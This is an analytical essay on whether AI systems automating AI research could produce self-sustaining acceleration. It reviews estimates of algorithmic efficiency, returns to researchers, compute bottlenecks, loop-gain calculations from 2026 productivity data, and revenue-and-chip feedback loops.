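Catching up can also be easier than reaching a capability for the first time, because a new model can be trained on an older one's answers. DistilBERT, a small language model trained this way, kept 97 percent of the older model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computing. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the computing used to train the older model. A laboratory trying to exceed every existing model has no stronger model whose answers it can use.

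Better data may explain much of the rest. Laboratories now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialist firms for more. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If data caused most of the progress, counting only the laboratories' own staff leaves out many of the people who produced that progress.

A tenfold gain each year would make training a million times more efficient in six years. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the modest differences between the algorithms of GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. As mentioned earlier, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is well below tenfold, but it reflects progress at only one fairly low level of performance.

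### Improvements that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by adding and removing individual innovations in small models. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only some of their parts at a time brought the total to about 76, or 1.5-fold a year over 11 years.

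They then trained models of different sizes, using two designs. The older design, called an LSTM, reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, can compare many pieces of text at once and is the basis of today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew without any new invention.

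Extending these trends to about 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data for another factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the total, measured logarithmically. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20 percent of progress.

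The extrapolation extends to about 100,000 times as many calculations as the largest LSTM experiments used (less than 10<sup>17</sup>), so a small error in the slope would have a large effect. The experiments also left out improvements in data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in the computing power used for training, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

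If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the usual estimates of *r* attribute to recent researchers gains that came from the transformer, which was invented in 2017. Efficiency measured against an LSTM could keep rising for years merely because companies bought more chips. In one of their examples, the efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern models rises by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

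This does not prove that progress would stop if computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to train large models. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small models. Such methods might be scarce, but the historical record can't show whether they are, because the largest laboratories have had little reason to look for them.

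### From efficiency gains to returns on researchers

Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds similar growth at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. A simple estimate of *r* is the logarithm of the efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of staff growth.

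| Efficiency gain per year | *r* if staff triple each year | *r* if staff double each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

With staff tripling, *r* ranges from about 0.4 to about 2.1 depending only on which efficiency estimate is used. Doubling the staff would eventually make training 1.3 times as efficient at the low end and more than four times as efficient at the high end.

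The growth ratio overestimated *r* for chess, but the same problem is smaller here. If λ is about 0.4, as it was for chess, and staff triple every year, a small gap between current and long-run growth would halve in less than two years.

Other problems are more serious. The lower efficiency estimates cover 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures start in 2022. Staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, so they overstate growth in the number of researchers if companies have hired these other staff faster. They also leave out university researchers, whose ideas the laboratories use. If academic research grew more slowly than the laboratories did, total research effort grew more slowly than laboratory staff, and the true *r* is higher than in the table.

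Leaving out computing power has the opposite effect. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a laboratory's staff and its computing power for experiments both tripled, an *r* of 1 describes the effect of doubling both, and doubling only the researchers would achieve less.

### Where the computing goes

Most research computing goes to experiments and other training runs that do not directly produce a released model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Later studies found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models.

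These figures show that laboratories consider experiments valuable, but not how much progress would slow without them. A company may run many weak experiments because it has the chips. It may also run unnecessarily large ones to save its researchers' time.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimated how researchers and equipment together produced progress on two standard tasks in computer vision, an older branch of AI. They found that deep learning research relied much more on capital, which here mainly means computing, than traditional research does. This supports treating computing as a separate input, but vision research in universities is weak evidence about laboratories with hundreds of thousands of chips.

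### Researchers and experiments as substitutes

Researchers can partly replace experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. They can find bugs before starting a run, stop a failing run early, or test an idea on a smaller model. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its research costs will use σ percent more computing per researcher.

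The standard formula combines the number of researchers, *N*, and experiment compute, *C*, into research effort, *E*:

$$E = \left[w\,C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-w)\,N^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight *w* describes how important computing is at the starting point, where *N* and *C* equal 1. Doubling both inputs always doubles *E*.

Take equal weights of 0.5 and a σ of 0.833, which makes the inner exponent −0.2 and the outer exponent −5. If the number of researchers grows without limit while computing stays fixed, *N*<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks to zero. Only the computing term is left:

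$$E_{\max} = (0.5 \times 1)^{-5} = 32$$

An unlimited number of researchers could therefore raise effort at most 32-fold, and the immediate rate of progress by the same factor if λ is 1. At a λ of 0.5, which allows for duplicated work, the maximum speedup would be the square root of 32, or 5.7. The maximum also depends heavily on the weights. If computing had a weight of two-thirds, effort could rise only 7.6-fold.

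| σ (equal weights, fixed computing) | Effort with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 900 times | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 300 | No limit |

The elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, σ, matters little when a company doubles its staff, but a great deal if it can suddenly run hundreds of artificial researchers for every human. A laboratory's past growth is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a much larger increase in researchers alone, particularly since its computing power grew at the same time.

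Even without a hard limit, the need for computing can greatly reduce the returns to researchers. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If σ is 1, a cost-minimising company spends on each input in proportion to its weight, so researchers would have a weight of one-third. An *r* of 1 for both inputs together would then fall to about 0.33 for researchers alone, and the 2.1 in the earlier table to 0.7.

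### Two values of σ from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 but contain only 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. They used estimates of staff, wages, computing and chip rental prices to examine how computing per researcher changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

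They estimated σ in two ways. Their baseline model treats computing as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace computing. Their alternative model instead uses the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest AI models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

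The same facts can support both answers, as a hypothetical laboratory shows. It first spends $50 million each on researchers and research computing. A few years later, it spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on computing. Wages have not changed, the price of computing has halved, and its largest models need eight times as much computing as before.

The laboratory now has twice as many researchers and 12 times as much computing, so computing per researcher has risen sixfold. That rise, in response to a halving of the price, implies a σ of about 2.6. But each experiment at the size of the laboratory's largest models now needs eight times as much computing, so it costs four times as much even at half the price. The laboratory can afford only 1.5 times as many of these experiments, which is a quarter fewer per researcher. That fall, in response to a fourfold rise in price, implies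 a σ of about 0.2.

The right answer depends on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. If a laboratory could always test ideas on models of the same size, the baseline model would be better. But some methods work only on large models. Training with human feedback, for example, may do little for a model like GPT-2 despite its success with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Other methods look good in small tests but work less well at scale.

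Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline model were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not change σ. It changes σ drastically, which is evidence against the baseline model. But the alternative model relies more heavily on the weakest data.

They had one figure, OpenAI's 2024 ratio of 1 to 3 between research and training computing, and applied it to every laboratory in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies a ratio of 9 to 1, although the two figures may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation, but if the ratio changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong.

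The standard errors, which allow for uncertain data, are 0.66 for the baseline and 0.42 for the alternative. Within two standard errors of the estimates, σ stays above 1.2 in one model and below 0.8 in the other. More observations of the same kind would therefore not resolve the disagreement, because it comes mainly from how each model defines an experiment.

### What researchers expect from more staff

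Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, had joined their company, increasing the amount of thinking 900-fold. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual pace, and the copies would run on additional machines.

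The researchers expected AI progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times as fast. One thought ten years of progress would take four or five years, while another thought 60 years of progress would take three. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle, and one said experiments were already waiting for machines.

The researchers disagreed about how much they would gain from better planning. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments on smaller models wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to tenfold. Their estimates for avoiding all bugs ranged from 5 percent to fivefold, partly because some counted only coding errors as bugs, while others included experiments designed to answer the wrong question.

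A 2- to 20-fold speedup from a 900-fold increase implies an average elasticity of 0.10 to 0.44. This isn't enough to determine σ, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.833 and no duplicated work would give the same tenfold speedup as a σ of 1 and a λ of 0.68. The researchers were also estimating AI progress as a whole, which includes the benefits of larger training runs, so their answers may understate how much faster algorithms would improve.

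Extra researchers can get in one another's way even when there is plenty of computing power. One interviewee warned that researchers might spend their time reviewing each other's code. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell similarly argued that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may be limited by how well they can divide up a problem and recombine the results.

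The interviews are weak evidence. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they probably expect faster progress than most of their colleagues. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI systems did much of the coding at these companies. The interviewers asked about a huge increase in staff but not a comparable increase in computing power, so the answers can't show which would help more.

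### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

In their 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill argued that economists would now learn more from controlled experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They proposed randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improved its software. Random assignment would rule out reverse causation, which may affect Whitfill and Wu's data.

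They also wanted to separate the effects of better data and better algorithms by changing one while holding the other fixed. Further experiments would test whether methods developed on small models still work on large ones. Testing a method at the size of the largest models takes as much computing power as training one of them, so only a few companies could do it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people, or survey its managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

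The table for different values of σ shows a weakness in that survey. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 47 percent if it is 2.58, and no manager could predict progress accurately enough to distinguish the two. The answers would still help to estimate the weights, which matter for small changes. To estimate σ, an experiment would have to change the ratio of researchers to computing much more, perhaps tenfold. Ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by 1.8 at the lower σ and by 4.6 at the higher.

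Some of the proposed work has begun. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs is a controlled test of how improvements change with scale, though its models were tiny by current standards. In July 2026, METR measured how much an AI agent could speed up the training of a small language model as it spent more money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

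That result comes from a single run, and the human cost comes from interviews. The agent's budget paid for its thinking and its experiments, so the test can't separate a shortage of good ideas from a shortage of computing. Randomly allocating researchers and computing inside a laboratory would separate the two, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed this among the evidence they hoped companies would provide.

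## Whether artificial researchers would create a strong feedback loop

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, the loop gain would equal *r*, the returns to research. Progress would accelerate by itself as long as *r* stayed above 1. The most detailed published estimate of *r* for that situation is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At present AI does only part of the research, and a rough calculation from 2026 implies a loop gain of about 0.56. Reasonable changes to the inputs can move either number to the other side of 1.

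### Full automation on fixed hardware

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI researchers that write papers. One AI starts out writing one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (an *r* of about 0.63), the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (an *r* of about 1.7), the first three last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and in the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

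A loop below the threshold could still bring a year of fast progress. If the first doubling after full automation takes one month and *r* is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this very roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress from all sources, including more and better chips.

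The first doubling could be that quick because there would be so many AI researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If the AI needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would at first do the work of only a few thousand experts.

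To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson start from the values for software that Erdil and colleagues calculated, and give the most weight to computer vision, at 1.4. They argue that this figure leaves out two kinds of progress. Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains. Each could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, so their best guess is 1 to 4. But all the data come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so they lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers.

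### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes similar adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (computer vision, 2012–2022) | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity 2.5 |
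| Methods used after the main training run improve too | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, which made new kinds of algorithm worthwhile | 1.7 | At a fixed level of performance, efficiency in vision doubled every 16 months instead of every 9 |
| Researchers use up some of the easier improvements before full automation | 1.2 | Assumes that *r* falls steadily towards a limit |

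The direction of each adjustment is plausible, but the sizes are uncertain and their effects multiply. If the capability factor were 1.7 instead of 2, the final *r* would be about 1.0, which is the threshold. If it were 2.5, *r* would be 1.5. Without the two upward adjustments, *r* would be 0.4.

Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from a third of their median to three times their median, or 0.4 to 3.6, and treat equal proportional steps as equally likely. This puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1, which is why they say that progress will probably (about 60 percent) accelerate after full automation. That percentage comes from their judgement about the range, so it is not separate evidence.

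Chan and colleagues are more confident, citing central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI from the 2025 essay by Ho and Whitfill. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But if those estimates describe what happened when researchers and computing power grew together, giving researchers the one-third weight used earlier would lower *r* to between 0.4 and 0.6.

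### How long an acceleration could last

No software can improve forever on the same computers, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to automate all AI research could become between a million (10<sup>6</sup>) and ten million billion (10<sup>16</sup>) times more efficient to train before reaching a limit.

They arrive at this range by comparing AI with the brain. A person's brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations while learning over a lifetime, and they assume that training such an AI would take about 10<sup>28</sup>. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a 10,000-fold gain, though they allow for anything from 100-fold to a million-fold. They also list ways to learn more efficiently than people do, such as studying only relevant and well-presented material, and estimate that these could add another 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold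 gain. They admit that much of this is guesswork. The largest gain they could find in Epoch AI's historical data was about 100-fold, for models at the level of GPT-2.

In their model, *r* falls by the same amount each time efficiency doubles. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the limit on efficiency is at the middle of their range, *r* reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, when efficiency has risen roughly 70-fold. After that, progress slows.

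Even before then, the acceleration is slight. They put the immediate effect of doubling the number of AI researchers at 0.3 doublings of the pace of progress, because copies duplicate one another's work and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. With that value and an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. Most of the speed in this middle scenario therefore comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over from human researchers, rather than from the feedback afterwards.

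Davidson and Houlden estimate that this jump would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They use the scenario from Forethought's interviews, with 30 copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple model with equal weights on thinking and computing, the extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking by a factor of 5.5, which multiply to about 15. Faster thinking helps more because one researcher working quickly doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements.

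They ran the model with many combinations of these assumptions and found a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in one year, and an 18 percent chance that at least ten years would. Fitting three years of progress into one is a different event from *r* exceeding 1. A large initial jump could achieve it even while progress was slowing down, and a small jump might not even with an *r* above 1.

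Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that such an acceleration would last beyond one tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Training time is another obstacle, because the largest runs can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run of that length, artificial researchers could produce only about four generations of models a year, however quickly they thought. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model three times as quickly and still have a tenfold gain left to make it more capable. Having to shorten runs would delay an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it. Companies can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

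They are also unsure whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If so, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an acceleration on fixed hardware. The same uncertainty led Whitfill and Wu to two incompatible values of σ.

### The loop gain today

With partial automation, *e* is no longer 1. Cunningham and colleagues build it up from their estimate that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. If each ECI point then raises research effort by *u* log points, the loop gain is

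$$e \times r = 6.5 \times u \times r$$

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled every year. The gain then exceeds 1 if *u* is above 1/6.5, or 0.154. They describe this threshold as 15 percent more research effort for each ECI point. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, and those points would have to double research effort to keep progress going at the same rate.

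They compare this with what AI has added so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. In between, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that AI made them roughly four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives

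$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} = 0.087, \qquad e \times r = 6.5 \times 0.087 \times 1 = 0.56$$

So each ECI point added about 9 percent, well below the 15 percent needed. A loop gain of 0.56 is still substantial. If it stayed constant, feedback would eventually multiply the growth from outside sources by 2.3.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and Cunningham and colleagues use it to show that even a generous estimate falls short. It relies on employees' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. It also covers only their own tasks, while research also needs computing power for experiments. If researchers' work has a weight of one-third in research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies effort by only 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or 1.6. That lowers *u* to 0.029 and the loop gain to 0.19.

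Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that each ECI point now adds more than earlier ones did, because progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than progress from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, *u* would be 0.17 and the loop gain for those points would be 1.13. With a one-third weight on researchers' work, the loop gain would be only 0.38.

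### If efficiency is growing tenfold a year

The value of 1 for *r* depends on the 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as Ho more recently guessed, and research effort still only triples, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold for *u* would drop from 15 percent to about 7 percent. The reported 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

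The table repeats this arithmetic for other sizes of productivity gain, assuming in each case that the gain took 16 ECI points.

| Productivity gain from AI | Loop gain at *r* = 1 | Loop gain at *r* = 2.1 | Loop gain at *r* = 1, with a one-third weight on researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.19 |
| 8-fold | 0.84 | 1.77 | 0.28 |

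The reversal at a fourfold gain is less convincing than it looks because it combines a new estimate of progress with an old estimate of effort. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the loop gain would be below 1 again.

Effort has probably grown faster than that if AI has been as useful as Anthropic's staff say. At 14 ECI points a year, a *u* of 0.087 means AI alone multiplied research effort by about 3.4 each year. The threefold growth in staff and computing power brings the total to about tenfold. Efficiency and effort would then be growing at the same rate, so *r* would be back at 1 and the loop gain at 0.56. If the fourfold gain is counted in estimating *e*, it has to be counted in estimating *r* as well.

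Ho made his estimate in February 2026, before some of the productivity gain, so the two don't cover exactly the same period. Effort may have grown threefold to tenfold a year over the period he had in mind. A loop gain slightly above 1 is therefore possible, but only if the fourfold gain is real, applies to research as a whole and came mostly after the progress Ho described.

### Pricing an ECI point in extra copies

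Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate *u* without relying on self-reported productivity. A company can get more AI research either by using a better model or by running more copies of the same one. According to older estimates, one ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies. If a company spends a share *S* of its research budget on running AI researchers, then *u* is between 0.15*S* and 0.3*S*.

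If *S* were 10 percent, *u* would be 0.015 to 0.03 and the loop gain, with *r* at 1, would be 0.1 to 0.2. The gain would reach the threshold only if AI researchers accounted for at least half of all research spending, and at the lower value even all of it would fall slightly short.

If AI did all the research and experiments cost nothing, *S* would be 1 and *e* would be between 1 and 2. Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment, which doubled *r* because better training makes AI more capable, is at the top of that range. But the trade-off estimates date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks and models.

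No company publishes *S*. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for its own work with coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but that could mean a rise from 0.1 to 10 percent or from 0.01 to 1 percent. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

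### What AI has added to research so far

The evidence from companies in 2026 all points to a growing contribution, but none of it measures research effort directly.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Self-assessment |
| Anthropic's survey about Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as productive | Self-assessment |
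| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | About 8 times as many lines as in 2024 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Over 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26 percent in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early in the year | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work |
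| Anthropic's comparison of research decisions | Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025 | A choice between options is easier to score than a research programme |

If *r* is 1, even the eightfold rise in code would not imply a loop gain above 1. Treating it as an eightfold rise in research effort over 16 ECI points gives a gain of 0.84. Because the rise started in 2024, it probably took more than 16 points, which would make the gain smaller.

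The 26 percent figure implies only a modest gain in speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74 percent, so the true effect could be greater. The growth in AI's share matters more than its current level, because a share that has risen by 25 percentage points in about half a year could soon be much higher.

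Tests of whole research tasks give mixed results. AI systems generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but often fail at difficult debugging. GPT-6 can't complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues also describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference.

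Surveys might overstate the lasting benefit of AI because agents may soon run out of easy improvements, as one did when METR tested it on training a small language model. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to picking apples, where further effort adds little once the fruit within reach is gone. If most AI contributions are of this kind, productivity could jump when a new model arrives and then fall back once the model has made the improvements it can find.

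Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but consider newer systems likely to be approaching it. They cite a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues that supports the first claim better than the second, because it shows a shortfall even with a generous estimate but does not measure how quickly the shortfall is closing. Several of the co-authors work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, which gives them better information than most outsiders and a stake in how the public sees the technology.

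### Tasks that only people can do

Cunningham and colleagues cite Benjamin Jones (2025) for the argument that, if computing for AI researchers grows much faster than the human workforce, bottlenecks make each additional unit of computing less useful. This is a reason to doubt that partial automation can achieve very much.

The argument is strongest when every project needs all of its tasks, one after another, and nothing can replace a missing one. Suppose people must still do a fraction *h* of the original work, and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people did. Research then goes faster by a factor of

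$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

| Work that people must still do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If people must do 10 percent of the work, even perfect AI makes research only ten times as fast. The feedback loop weakens well before research reaches that limit, because the loop depends on how much each further improvement in AI speeds up research. When AI works at human speed, its tasks take up 90 percent of the time, so making them 1 percent faster makes research about 0.9 percent faster. When AI is 10 times as fast, its tasks take up only 47 percent of the time, so the same improvement makes research about 0.5 percent faster. At 1,000 times, they take up less than 1 percent, and the improvement makes research less than 0.01 percent faster.

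A loop can therefore stop itself. If *r* is 1.5 and a 1 percent improvement in software makes AI 1 percent faster, the loop gain starts at 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35. It drops below 1 once AI is about 4.5 times as fast as people, long before AI is dramatically superhuman.

The main reply is that the human share need not stay at 10 percent. In this example, the maximum speed doubles each time the human share halves, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5. If better AI takes over tasks quickly enough, the limit keeps rising and the acceleration can continue. In Davidson and colleagues' formal model, bottlenecks likewise do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

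The outcome therefore depends on how easily AI can take over the last few tasks, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks those will be. The tasks automated early are a poor guide, since companies start with the easiest work. AI may take much longer to learn to choose problems worth years of effort than to learn to write code, partly because it takes so long to find out whether a choice was good.

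Researchers can also change how they work so that they need less of whatever is scarce. If human judgement is the bottleneck, a company can run ten small experiments instead of asking a senior researcher to choose the best one. This weakens the assumption that nothing can replace a missing task, though in this example computing power becomes the next bottleneck.

Even a successful loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skill of optimising algorithms, where a computer can check results quickly, from the broad abilities that matter to most of the economy. If broad abilities depend on data that AI can't generate for itself, they could keep improving at the old pace while algorithmic efficiency accelerates. AI can test its own attempts and learn from the results in AI research, mathematics and coding, but in biology it may have to wait for slow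 and expensive experiments.

### Revenue and chips

In practice the stock of computers keeps growing, partly because revenue from better AI pays for more chips. Forethought's earlier piece on the three feedback loops gave the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements. The loops with the best chances are also the slowest, because factories and data centres take years to build.

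Two feedback loops that would each fade out alone can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware raises the yearly amount of progress by 0.6 percent in that technology and by 0.5 percent in the other. To keep growing at a constant percentage rate, a technology needs its yearly progress to rise by 1 percent for every 1 percent it improves. At 0.6 percent, neither could manage this alone. But when both improve by 1 percent, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so growth in both accelerates.

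Davidson and colleagues derive the general condition that the technological and economic loops together must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. The date means little, because no real economy can grow infinitely fast, but the simulation suggests that once software research needs no people, automating a small share of other work might be enough to overcome diminishing returns.

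Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI itself. If we leave out data and assume that a company's computing budget grows in proportion to its revenue, it becomes

$$6.5\,u\,r + 6.5\,y + 6.5\,y\,r\,S_C > 1$$

*y* is the extra revenue that each ECI point brings, in log points, and *S<sub>C</sub>* is the share of research spending that goes to computing. The first term represents the software loop, the second represents revenue that pays for larger training runs, and the third represents revenue that pays for more experiments and more AI researchers.

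They don't put numbers into this version, but the estimates already described allow a rough attempt. With *r* at 1 and *S<sub>C</sub>* at two-thirds, the total exceeds 1 if *y* is above 0.04 when the software loop is 0.56, or above 0.075 when it is 0.19. Revenue grew by 0.07 to 0.10 per ECI point at OpenAI and by 0.18 at Anthropic, while capital spending at the four largest technology companies grew by 0.04 to 0.05. On these figures, AI progress might already be near or above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, even though the software loop alone is well below it.

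There are good reasons not to believe this. The ratios are not elasticities, and some of the extra spending may only raise the price of chips. If the combined gain had been above 1 since 2024, the ECI should have risen by more points each year than the year before, but it has risen at a steady rate. Two years of data can't rule out a gain slightly above 1, but they suggest the true *y* is lower than the ratios.

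By this calculation, the economic loop could matter as much as the software loop. Even if *y* were only 0.02, a fifth of OpenAI's ratio from 2024 to 2025, revenue would add about 0.2 to the total, as much as the software loop contributes when researchers' work has a one-third weight.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 8 percent. These forecasts predate most of the productivity gains that companies reported in 2026.

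More recent predictions are mostly about automation. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

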